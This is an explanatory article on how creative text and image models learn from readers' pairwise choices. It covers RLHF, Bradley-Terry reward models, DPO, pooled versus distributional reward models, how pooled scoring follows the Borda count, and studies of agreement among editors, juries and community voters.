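# Training Creative Models for One Shared Reader or for Many Different Readers

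## How creative models learn from readers' choices

Models that write fiction or make pictures usually learn in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large collection of existing text or images. The developer then adjusts it towards outputs that people like. Most of the evidence about what people like comes from choices in which someone sees two stories or four pictures that answer the same request and picks one. The best-known way to use these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT and is also used by developers of image generators.

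Some readers want plain prose and a tidy plot, which others find dull. Tastes in pictures differ just as much, and the word "reader" can cover people who look at them too. A developer can pool everyone's choices into one score, model the spread of opinion, keep a separate score for each group of readers, or let each user direct the model. Most of these options build on the same method of turning choices into a score and then using the score to change what the model produces.

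### From choices to a score

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the pipeline that later developers copied. They hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers produces 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. The prompts included factual questions, summaries and open-ended requests. One illustrative prompt is a request for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach.

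Other developers show only two outputs and ask how strongly the rater prefers one. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, early work used an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each answer to a winner and a loser before training. A slight preference for a story therefore counted the same as a strong one. Midjourney and most other popular image generators show several pictures for each request, and Lambert writes that the companies train on which one the user selects.

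Developers also prefer to collect choices on outputs from the model they are training, or from a closely related one, because such data works better in the next round of training. The drawback for fiction is that if the model already writes in one style, raters choose between two samples of that style and cannot choose any other style.

A reward model is a model that learns from these choices to give any output a score. Developers usually build it from a language model, with a final layer that produces a single number. To connect scores to choices they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt x and outputs A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B):

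$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters really made look as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss over all recorded comparisons, where y<sub>c</sub> is the output the rater chose and y<sub>r</sub> the one the rater rejected:

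$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

If the model scores the chosen story 1 point above the other, the loss on that comparison is about 0.31. If it scores the chosen story 1 point below, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the rater's order. The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of them. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

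Real choices may not follow the formula. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that the fitted scores are then the ones whose predicted choice probabilities come closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that raters saw more often. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

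Fitting a Bradley-Terry model always returns an answer, even when no single ranking describes the readers. Suppose a third of readers rank three stories A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three stories the same score, although every reader has a definite favorite.

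### From a score to a generator

The simplest use of a reward model is to generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score. RLHF goes further and changes the generator itself. The generator writes, the reward model scores what it wrote, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

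$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the generator in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model, and β sets how strongly the generator is penalized for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the generator close to the kind of output that the reward model scores accurately, and it preserves variety, because without it the generator can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

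This problem has an exact solution. The best generator multiplies the starting model's probability of each output by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two stories, and 60 percent of raters prefer the first. The stories' Bradley-Terry scores then differ by log(60/40), about 0.41. With β at 1, the trained generator writes the two stories in the ratio 60 to 40. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1. Lowering β therefore turns a modest majority among the raters into near-certainty in the output, even though the raters' opinions have not changed.

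Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They turned the exact solution around, so that an output's score equals β times the log of how much more likely the trained generator makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the generator directly:

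$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO training raises the probability of the chosen story and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the model currently ranks them in the wrong order. The comparison with π<sub>ref</sub> still penalizes drift. In tests on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual reinforcement learning. It is simpler and needs less computation, but it still assumes that each output has one score, fitted to all readers' choices.

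### When two raters disagree and neither is wrong

Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results side by side without saying which is better. Both poems are competent, and a rater can prefer either one without making a mistake, because the choice has no right answer in the way that a question about who is president of the United States does.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if people can conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority from all backgrounds would accept it. An answer is reasonable if it has only suggestive evidence, or the support of a significant part of the population. Most judgments about fiction and pictures are of the second kind. In their view, standard RLHF nevertheless fits the average preference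 and treats human variation "as noise instead of signal".

Fleiss' kappa measures how much a group of raters agree beyond chance. It is the difference between the share of rater pairs that agree and the share expected to agree by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When raters choose between two options and each is chosen half the time, raw agreement of 73 percent gives a kappa of about 0.46.

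That figure is close to what developers see in ordinary language tasks. The contractors hired by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. The researchers also divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. The models predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for raters in the training groups. So the contractors seem to have judged by largely the same standard. But they had passed the same screening test and followed the same written instructions, and many of the prompts had nothing to do with art. For short literary texts, *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports only minimal agreement between readers.

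Low agreement can mean that tastes differ, or only that raters were careless, tired or nearly indifferent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent. Without a record of who made each choice, it is impossible to tell whether the 60–40 split above came from a population in which six readers in ten always prefer the first story, or from readers who all lean slightly towards it and pick it six times in ten.

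Researchers often reduce noise by asking several people and keeping the majority's answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. This may well have removed errors, but it would also have removed any consistent minority taste, and we can't tell which happened from the rise in agreement alone. A better way to tell them apart is to show the same person the same pair again, because a careless rater will switch answers more often than a reader with an unusual taste. This test is imperfect, since preferences can shift while a rater works through a long series of examples.

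Counting the differences between a model's outputs does not establish how many readers are happy with them. A generator could write ten stories with different settings and plots but the same smooth, reassuring prose, and a reader who dislikes that prose would like none of them. Another system could give each user only one kind of story and still serve many different readers, provided it chooses the right kind for each. Finding out how many readers are happy requires asking them, or at least predicting their individual choices.

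### Designs for one reader or several

By default, developers fit a pooled reward model to the choices of many people, with no record of who chose what. The training data need only include prompts, pairs of responses and which response in each pair was chosen. The model's scores describe a consensus reader, an imaginary person whose taste best accounts for all the choices together. Chung and colleagues cite research attributing the sameness of much machine-written fiction to this averaging of tastes.

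A distributional reward model outputs a spread of scores for each work instead of a single number, so the developer can distinguish a story that everyone finds acceptable from one that some readers love and others dislike. Anonymous comparisons can be enough to train it, but the spread is easier to estimate when several people judge the same work. The developer still has to decide what to reward, such as the average score or the highest scores in the spread.

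Some developers use a mixture of reward heads, which combines a separate reward function for each group of readers with a rule for weighting the functions or choosing between them. This requires data that links each choice to a person or a group. Many datasets discard that link, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two collections that keep it, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The system also needs some sign of which group a new user belongs to. If each group is one person, the result is a personal reward model, and the main obstacle becomes the time, money and effort it takes to learn a person's taste well enough to use it.

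Steerable generation relies more on the user, who directs the model through instructions, reference works, settings or a saved profile. The developer needs training examples in which the output follows such directions, but few or no recorded choices from the particular user. The user has to know what they want and be able to express it.

A developer can also deliberately train a model to one taste, such as that of an editor, an art director or a small panel that agrees, instead of averaging many tastes. The mathematics is the same as for a pooled reward model, but the data is a smaller set of choices from people the developer picked for their judgment. Part of the difference from pooling is that the developer is open about whose taste the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own labelers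 and researchers. Every pooled model learns the preferences of some such group, whether or not its developer chose the members for their taste. A minority reader is someone whose taste differs from the majority's in that group, and who may or may not belong to a demographic minority.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Much of the vocabulary for these choices comes from Sorensen and colleagues, who distinguished three ways a model can be pluralistic. They wrote mainly about values and opinions, so their terms need some adapting for stories and pictures.

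An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. For a question about ethics, one response can summarize all the positions. The nearest equivalent for stories is a slate, a set of different outputs shown together so that the reader can choose, because a single story cannot be every reasonable story at once.

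A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a perspective or attribute when someone asks for it, which corresponds closely to steerable generation. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can hide differences among the people they describe. A "literary readers" setting, for example, would group together many people who disagree.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it. The similarly named distributional reward model estimates how scores for one work are spread, which does not by itself determine how often the generator should write such a work. If one reader in ten likes a certain kind of story, a model that matches the population writes that kind one time in ten, so readers who want it get other kinds the rest of the time unless they can also steer the model. The developer must also specify the population, and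 for open-ended requests there is often no record of how often people would give each answer.

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the same three terms but argues that they do not adequately specify how values are socially organized and contested. The same objection applies to taste, since readers also learn what to admire from schools, critics and one another.

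## A story that divides readers: pooled and distributional scores

Suppose a generator can answer a prompt with either of two stories. Story A is competent and conventional, and every reader values it at 0. Story B is stranger and polarizing. Of every 100 readers, 25 value it at +6 and the other 75 at −1, so most readers mildly prefer A and a minority strongly prefer B. B's mean value is 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 1 = +0.75, which is higher than A's.

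These values are on the Bradley-Terry scale. A reader who values B 1 point below A picks B 27 percent of the time, and a reader who values B 6 points above A picks B 99.8 percent of the time.

### How pooled training all but removes story B

The developer shows the pair to many readers and collects their choices anonymously. B's share of the choices is:

$$P(B \succ A) = 0.25\,\sigma(6) + 0.75\,\sigma(-1) = 0.25 \times 0.9975 + 0.75 \times 0.2689 \approx 0.451$$

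A pooled reward model has to fit this 45.1 percent with a single gap between two scores, log(0.451/0.549), or about −0.20. B therefore scores about 0.20 below A, although B's mean value is 0.75 higher.

Training the generator then magnifies the gap. If the starting model is equally likely to write either story, the trained generator writes B exp(−0.196/β) times as often as A, where β is the weight of the drift penalty.

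| Penalty weight β | Stories B for each story A | B's share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 2% |

With no penalty, the best generator writes only the top-scoring output (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*), so it never writes B.

B's fans already choose it almost every time, so even if it were worth +60 to them, raising its mean value to 14.25, its share of the choices would rise only to 45.2 percent. The lukewarm majority has far more influence. If B were worth −0.6 to them instead of −1, it would win 51.5 percent of the choices and score above A. *The Sign Estimator*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes this as a general flaw of the standard method, which can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

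A developer who somehow knew the mean values and trained on them would get the opposite result. With β at 0.1, the generator would write B about 1,800 times for each A, and three quarters of readers would nearly always get the story they like less. Showing both stories and letting each reader choose the one they prefer would average 1.5 in value, twice as much as giving everyone B.

### Pooled scores follow the Borda count

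Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what pooled fitting does in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as who made it. They proved that when hidden context matters, the fitted scores rank works by Borda count and not by mean value. The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. For a set of N works, their version is a work's average chance of winning a comparison:

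$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

The proof uses the fact that, in the best fit, each work's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. Raising a work's score raises its predicted wins, so a work with more wins must have a higher score. The result assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model is flexible enough to give each work any score. A small penalty on large scores, which developers often add, does not change the order.

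When readers always choose the work they value more, a work's Borda count is also its average percentile in the readers' own rankings. A reader's favorite gets the top percentile from that reader whether they like it slightly more or much more than the rest.

The Borda count is also different from majority rule. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs, a majority prefers the work with the higher mean value in every pair, and pooled fitting still gets the order wrong. Put in terms of stories, with readers who always pick the one they value more, it looks like this:

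| Story | Value to readers | Mean value | Share of choices won | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 to 60%, 0 to 40% | 6.0 | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 40% against X, 90% against Z | 0.60 |
| Z | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 40% against X, 10% against Y | 0.33 |

The count includes a work's comparison with itself, as half a win. X beats each of the others head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such winners among the known defects that reward models inherit from Borda. Y comes first because it is nearly everyone's first or second choice, while 40 percent of readers put X last. Pooled image scores can penalize deliberately ugly pictures in a similar way.

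The ranking also depends on which other works the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds a story C that is worth +3 to everyone. A beats C only 4.7 percent of the time, while B beats C 25.2 percent of the time because of its fans. On average across its two rivals, A now wins 29.8 percent of its comparisons and B wins 35.1 percent, so B scores above A even though no reader has changed their mind about either story.

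*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew opinion surveys. The researchers estimated how much each political group valued each answer, then varied how often the answers would appear in comparisons without removing any. The Borda ranking changed in 306 questions, and the top answer changed in 136. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than a quarter of the sampling was enough. They also proved that DPO, which has no separate reward model, follows the same Borda ranking, so switching to it does not avoid the problem.

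Pooling sometimes favors divisive work over bland work. Shirali and colleagues describe a population in which 90 percent of people prefer one answer by half a point, and the other 10 percent find it offensive and value it at −10. The offensive answer has the lower mean value but the higher Borda count. The minority's strong dislike counts for as little here as the strong liking of story B's fans did.

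### When pooling is harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the pooled ranking matches the ranking by mean value. Apart from some unusual distributions, the two agree if readers' deviations from each work's mean value are independent across works and have the same distribution for every work. Roughly, no work may be more polarizing than any other. Random carelessness that affects all works alike meets this condition. Stories A and B do not, because opinions of A don't vary, while opinions of B have a standard deviation of about 3.

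Pooling is also safe in the common case where every reader prefers one work to another, because the preferred work is higher in every reader's ranking and so has the higher Borda count. Most readers would probably prefer a story to the same story with its characters' names mixed up, and a pooled score should reliably reflect that. It is less reliable when a developer uses it to choose between two well-made works that appeal to different people.

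All this assumes that mean value is the right standard, which is debatable. Shirali and colleagues defend it by noting that raising all of one reader's scores equally changes none of that reader's choices, so it should not change the group's ranking either. They proved that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the readers' scores have this property, and equal weights give the mean. But they write that it is a social and policy question how to combine people's interests, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

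Another difficulty is that a +6 on the Bradley-Terry scale means only that a reader chooses B very consistently. A reader who is merely decisive would get the same score as one who loves the story.

### Estimating the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions of a distributional reward model, both from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

The mean-and-variance model outputs two numbers for each work, a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which describe a bell curve of scores. To predict a choice, it takes the chance that a random score from one curve exceeds a random score from the other. If a reader chose a over b, the loss is:

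$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula treats the two scores as independent, as if different readers had judged a and b, although the same reader judged both.

The categorical model uses ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 and outputs a probability for each. Its predicted chance that a beats b is the probability that a's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Training again minimizes the negative log probability of the reader's choice. Adding a small bonus for spreading the probabilities out made training more stable.

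A model can learn the spread from anonymous choices by comparing the same work with many others. B beats story C, which everyone values at +3, five times as often as A does. Against a weak story that everyone values at −3, B wins 91 percent of the time and A wins 95 percent. A work that often beats strong stories but loses to weak ones more often than expected probably has a wide spread.

The bell curve fits story B poorly, however. Under its formula, a work wins less than half of its comparisons with another only if its mean is lower. To predict B's 45.1 percent against A, the model must therefore put B's mean below A's, whatever spread it gives them, which is the same mistake the pooled model makes. The categorical model can put a quarter of the probability on high scores and the rest just below A, which is much closer to the truth. Neither version has a separate term for careless choices,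 so carelessness also widens the estimated spread.

The researchers first tested the idea on artificial data, in which each work is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, the number is the work's value to everyone. At 0.8 and above, half the population values the work at twice its number and half at zero. The mean still equals the number, but the Borda count falls from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8. The ordinary pooled model followed the Borda count, and the distributional models gave wide spreads to the works above 0.8.

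Their larger test used HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies from Anthropic. Some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. Because the prompts gave away which instruction applied, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. They then measured how much the models noticed the mixture:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within a work}}$$

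An r² near 1 means that differences between works account for most of the variation, and an r² near 0 means that hidden context does. For stories A and B, r² calculated from their true values is only 0.03. In the experiment, the mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture, while the categorical model had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the mixture without being given any information about it. However, they gave quite different figures for the same data, so a single r² is hard to interpret without another from the same kind of model. The two "tastes" in the experiment were sets of instructions, partly applied by a language model, and whether the method works as well on readers who disagree about fiction remains to be tested.

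### A cautious rule picks A and a hopeful one picks B

A spread can't train a generator until the developer chooses a rule that turns it back into one number. A quantile is one such rule. The 1st percentile of a work's scores is the value that only 1 percent of them fall below, and the 90th percentile is the value that 90 percent fall below. Applied to the readers' true values, the rules give:

| Rule | Story A | Story B | Choice |
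|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 0 | −1 | A |
| Median | 0 | −1 | A |
| Mean | 0 | +0.75 | B |
| 90th percentile | 0 | +6 | B |

Siththaranjan and colleagues scored replies by the 1st percentile to protect chatbots against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. They tested their models on 187 pairs of replies, each with one safe and one harmful reply. An ordinary pooled model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful reply in 25.1 percent of pairs. The categorical model did so in 32.1 percent when replies were scored by the mean, but in only 13.4 percent when they were scored by the 1st percentile, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66.2 percent. For the mean-and-variance model, the same change lowered the rate from 30.5 to 20.3 percent and accuracy by 2 points. The improvement therefore came from scoring by the 1st percentile,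 since models that predicted a spread but still scored by the mean did worse than the pooled model.

This rule makes sense for safety, because the developer wants to avoid replies that are very helpful by one standard and harmful by another. In fiction, it increases blandness. With β at 0.1 and a score of −1 for B, the generator writes B about once for every 22,000 copies of A, whereas B made up 12 percent of outputs under the pooled score.

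Combining a cautious rule with a bell curve is worse still. Suppose the mean-and-variance model had somehow learned B's true mean and standard deviation. The 1st percentile of that curve is −6.3, far below any reader's real opinion, because a bell curve is symmetrical and the fans' high scores stretch its lower tail as much as its upper one. If the fans came to value B at +10, the cautious score would fall to −9.3, although nobody liked the story any less.

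When the generator writes one story for an unknown reader, a high-quantile rule picks B, which three in four readers would rather not have. The rule may also reward works whose ratings vary because raters were careless. It is more useful for filling one place in a slate, where readers who dislike B can pick something else. Scoring each group separately would avoid mixing the +6 with the −1, but a rule that protected the worst-off group would still choose A.

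### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

Even with unlimited anonymous choices, the developer can't tell whether B has a higher mean value than A. In a second population where every reader values B at −0.20, readers would also choose B 45.1 percent of the time. The developer's data on the pair would be identical, but in this population B's mean value is below A's and the pooled score is correct.

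Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this for people who always pick what they value more. In their example, one work is worth 0 to everyone. The other is worth +3 to half the readers and −1 to the rest in one population, and +1 to half and −3 to the rest in another. Both populations split evenly between the two works, although the second work's mean value is +1 in the first population and −1 in the second. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any choice model in which probabilities vary smoothly with value, including Bradley-Terry. They showed that no method can guarantee to rank works by mean value better than chance for every possible population when there are at least two works and two types of reader, and no information about who made which choice. Comparisons with other works, such as those that revealed B's spread, help only if the developer also makes assumptions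 about how opinions vary.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that disagreement can also arise when readers have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. If 90 readers in 100 did that and the other 10 always chose A, B would win 45 percent of the time. A developer might average out noise, personalize for a lasting split, and ask a better question when readers are indifferent.

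### Rankings, repeated choices and response times

One remedy is to have readers rank three or more works. Suppose one reader ranks three stories B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if the readers ranked them A, B, C and C, B, A. But A is both readers' second choice in the first case and one reader's favorite in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this kind of example to prove that, among rules that award points by rank, Borda is essentially the only one that can be computed from pairwise totals. A rule that gave extra points for first place would need the full rankings.

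Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that rankings of three items can identify hidden types of reader that pairwise comparisons cannot. Some developers already collect such rankings, as Ouyang and colleagues did, but the standard training loss breaks them into pairs.

Another remedy is to record which choices came from the same person. Saravanan and colleagues proved that lasting disagreement on a pair equals twice the difference between the rate at which two different people disagree and the rate at which one person asked twice gives different answers. In the population with 25 fans in 100, two readers disagree about A and B 49.5 percent of the time, but a reader contradicts themselves only 29.6 percent of the time. In the population where everyone values B at −0.20, both rates are 49.5 percent.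 Letting readers say "no preference" also shows how many are indifferent. The researchers confirmed these results only on simulated data, and the method assumes that a reader's second answer does not depend on remembering the first. Two answers per reader can show that B is divisive, but not how much more the fans care, so they don't establish B's mean value.

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices by the same person to correct DPO approximately. In a simulation with three equally common types of user, whose favorite answers lay at −10, 0 and 10 on a scale, ordinary DPO favored answers near 0. The corrected version favored answers near −10 and 10, which had the highest mean value.

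Shirali and colleagues also found an exact method, which collects a choice from every type of reader on every pair and uses only the cases where all of them agree. A panel of four, with one fan of B and three other readers, represents the 25/75 population. Multiplying the Bradley-Terry probabilities shows that a unanimous panel is e<sup>3</sup>, or about 20, times as likely to choose B as A. The exponent is the sum of the four readers' values, 6 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 3, so dividing it by four gives the exact mean, 0.75. But only about 2 percent of panels are unanimous, and the developer discards the rest. They proved that with more than three types of reader, no loss applied directly to the generator can use the other panels and still guarantee the right answer. Training a reward model for each type and averaging them wastes less data but requires building and storing several models.

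Response times might make it unnecessary to know who the readers are. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold. Evidence builds up faster when the preference is stronger. Without the times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. In the running example, it implies that fans of B decide in about 36 percent of the time the other readers take, so quick choices would go mostly to B and slow ones mostly to A. In the population where everyone values B at −0.20, speed would be unrelated to which story a reader picked.

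Their method counts each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that is larger for quick responses, and takes the average. They estimate the threshold from the response times too. They proved that the result approaches the true mean preference as the data grows, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. In simulations, its error kept shrinking with more data, while Bradley-Terry's error leveled off.

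They also tested the methods on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They compared each method's estimate with the average of the participants' individual preferences, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. With 5,000 choices, their method reached about 0.998, a small improvement on the standard Bradley-Terry method, which already did well at about 0.994.

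The proof assumes that all readers have the same decision threshold, although some people are more cautious than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) handles such differences by comparing response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those made by one person. The method matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61 to 83 percent of the data, but the response times in that test were simulated, and grouping choices by person again requires rater labels.

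Fiction presents an extra problem, because the time a reader takes to choose between two stories includes the time spent reading them. With long stories, the reading time could easily hide the difference between a quick decision and a slow one. Pictures are more promising, since people can take in two at a glance, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports gains from a related method on an image-preference task. Recording the times would take almost no effort, but according to Echenique and colleagues, the standard preference datasets for language models don't include them.

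## How much taste is shared: learning from editors, juries and votes

Pooled scores are less of a problem if readers largely agree, and there is some reason to think they do. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research in which expert readers agreed closely when they ranked prose and poetry. If a model can learn the standard these experts share, the consensus reader may be a good one to write for.

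### Judgments that people had already made

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest evidence, a dataset called CreativePreferences with 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from computer code to jokes. The researchers collected judgments that people had made for their own reasons, such as accepting a manuscript or upvoting a story, instead of hiring raters. About 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and nearly all the rest come from vote and engagement totals. The researchers turned the data into 42 prediction tasks.

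The judgments come in three kinds. Gatekeepers accept or reject each work that reaches them, as a publisher does with manuscripts. Expert curators pick a few winners from a large pool, such as when a guest editor chooses the year's 50 best very short stories for the magazine Wigleaf. In community votes, many readers upvote or follow works, and a website adds up the results.

Spangher and colleagues split the preference for a text X into four parts:

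$$P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + \varepsilon(X)$$

V is what a program can check, such as how a story divides into paragraphs. A is what a written criterion can describe, such as whether the story keeps its rhythm when read aloud. T is what programs and criteria miss but a model can learn from examples. The last term, ε, contains noise and personal taste.

To measure these parts, the researchers trained several models on each task. One model uses only the results of the programs. Another also uses the scores a language model gave the text on each written criterion. The full model uses the text itself, with or without those scores. It resembles a pooled reward model, but it is trained on successes and failures rather than pairs.

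They report accuracy as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful work above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the learnable preference that programs and criteria capture together is then:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{programs and rubric}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full model}} - 0.5}$$

This comparison is fair only if the rubric is good. Automated methods proposed criteria from successful and unsuccessful texts, and the researchers kept searching until new criteria added little. For upvotes on stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers project a limit of 0.668. They also used how often the search still found something new to estimate what it had missed, a method ecologists use to count unseen species. But no professional editor wrote any of the criteria for the study,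 and an expert's rubric might do better.

### Fiction and humor, task by task

In code, mathematics, journalism and law, programs and rubrics capture at least 85 percent of the learnable preference. In humor, creative writing and peer review they capture 61 to 85 percent. The individual tasks in fiction and humor vary much more than that range suggests:

| What counts as success | Judges | Programs | Programs and rubric | Full model | Share captured |
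|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fiction** | | | | | |
| Publisher accepts a novel on Kindle Scout | Gatekeeper | 0.612 | 0.744 | 0.792 | 84% |
| Commercial deal for a RoyalRoad web serial | Gatekeeper | 0.554 | 0.566 | 0.486 | – |
| Moderators keep a post, four writing and book forums | Gatekeeper | 0.551 | 0.606 | 0.889 | 27% |
| Place in the Wigleaf Top 50 | Curator | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | All |
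| Pick for RoyalRoad's magazine | Curator | 0.510 | 0.624 | – | – |
| Upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit story forum | Community | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Followers on RoyalRoad | Community | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.699 | 66% |
| **Humor** | | | | | |
| Moderators keep a joke on r/Jokes | Gatekeeper | 0.603 | 0.904 | 0.923 | 96% |
| Moderators keep a post, five humor forums | Gatekeeper | 0.561 | 0.714 | 0.816 | 68% |
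| *Saturday Night Live* sketch airs | Gatekeeper | 0.55 | 0.49 | – | – |
| TV show picks a joke in its hashtag game | Curator | 0.569 | 0.703 | 0.732 | 88% |
| Top places in a *Washington Post* humor contest | Curator | 0.596 | 0.601 | 0.624 | 81% |
| Upvotes on r/Jokes | Community | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |

The 61 percent for fiction matches the average of the two community tasks. The moderation tasks have some of the highest AUCs, but moderators mostly enforce forum rules. Three of the four forums in the fiction row also discuss books and television, so that row is weak evidence about taste in stories. The Kindle Scout result comes from a small sample, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.94. For *Saturday Night Live* the researchers had only 72 scripts, and the decision to cut a sketch after dress rehearsal may depend on the performance more than the script.

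Upvotes on r/WritingPrompts are the best test for fiction. A story counts as successful if its score reaches 10, and the researchers balanced successful and unsuccessful stories by length. The full model ranks a successful story above an unsuccessful one 79 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.79). When the researchers removed the influence of 70 suspect features, such as paragraph breaks and dialogue punctuation, the AUC fell to 0.737, still well above the rubric's 0.665. So a model can learn something about what these readers like that the rubric doesn't capture.

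Part of it appears to be style. For a prompt about a necromancer, the rubric favored a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, while the full model favored a first-person account with no dialogue. Across 7,236 machine-written stories, the rubric favored escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. On real stories, when the two models chose different winners for the same prompt, the readers' favorite matched the full model's choice 1.5 times as often as the rubric's. This is good evidence for learning from readers' choices rather than a list of rules, and it suggests that the consensus reader's taste is not always dull.

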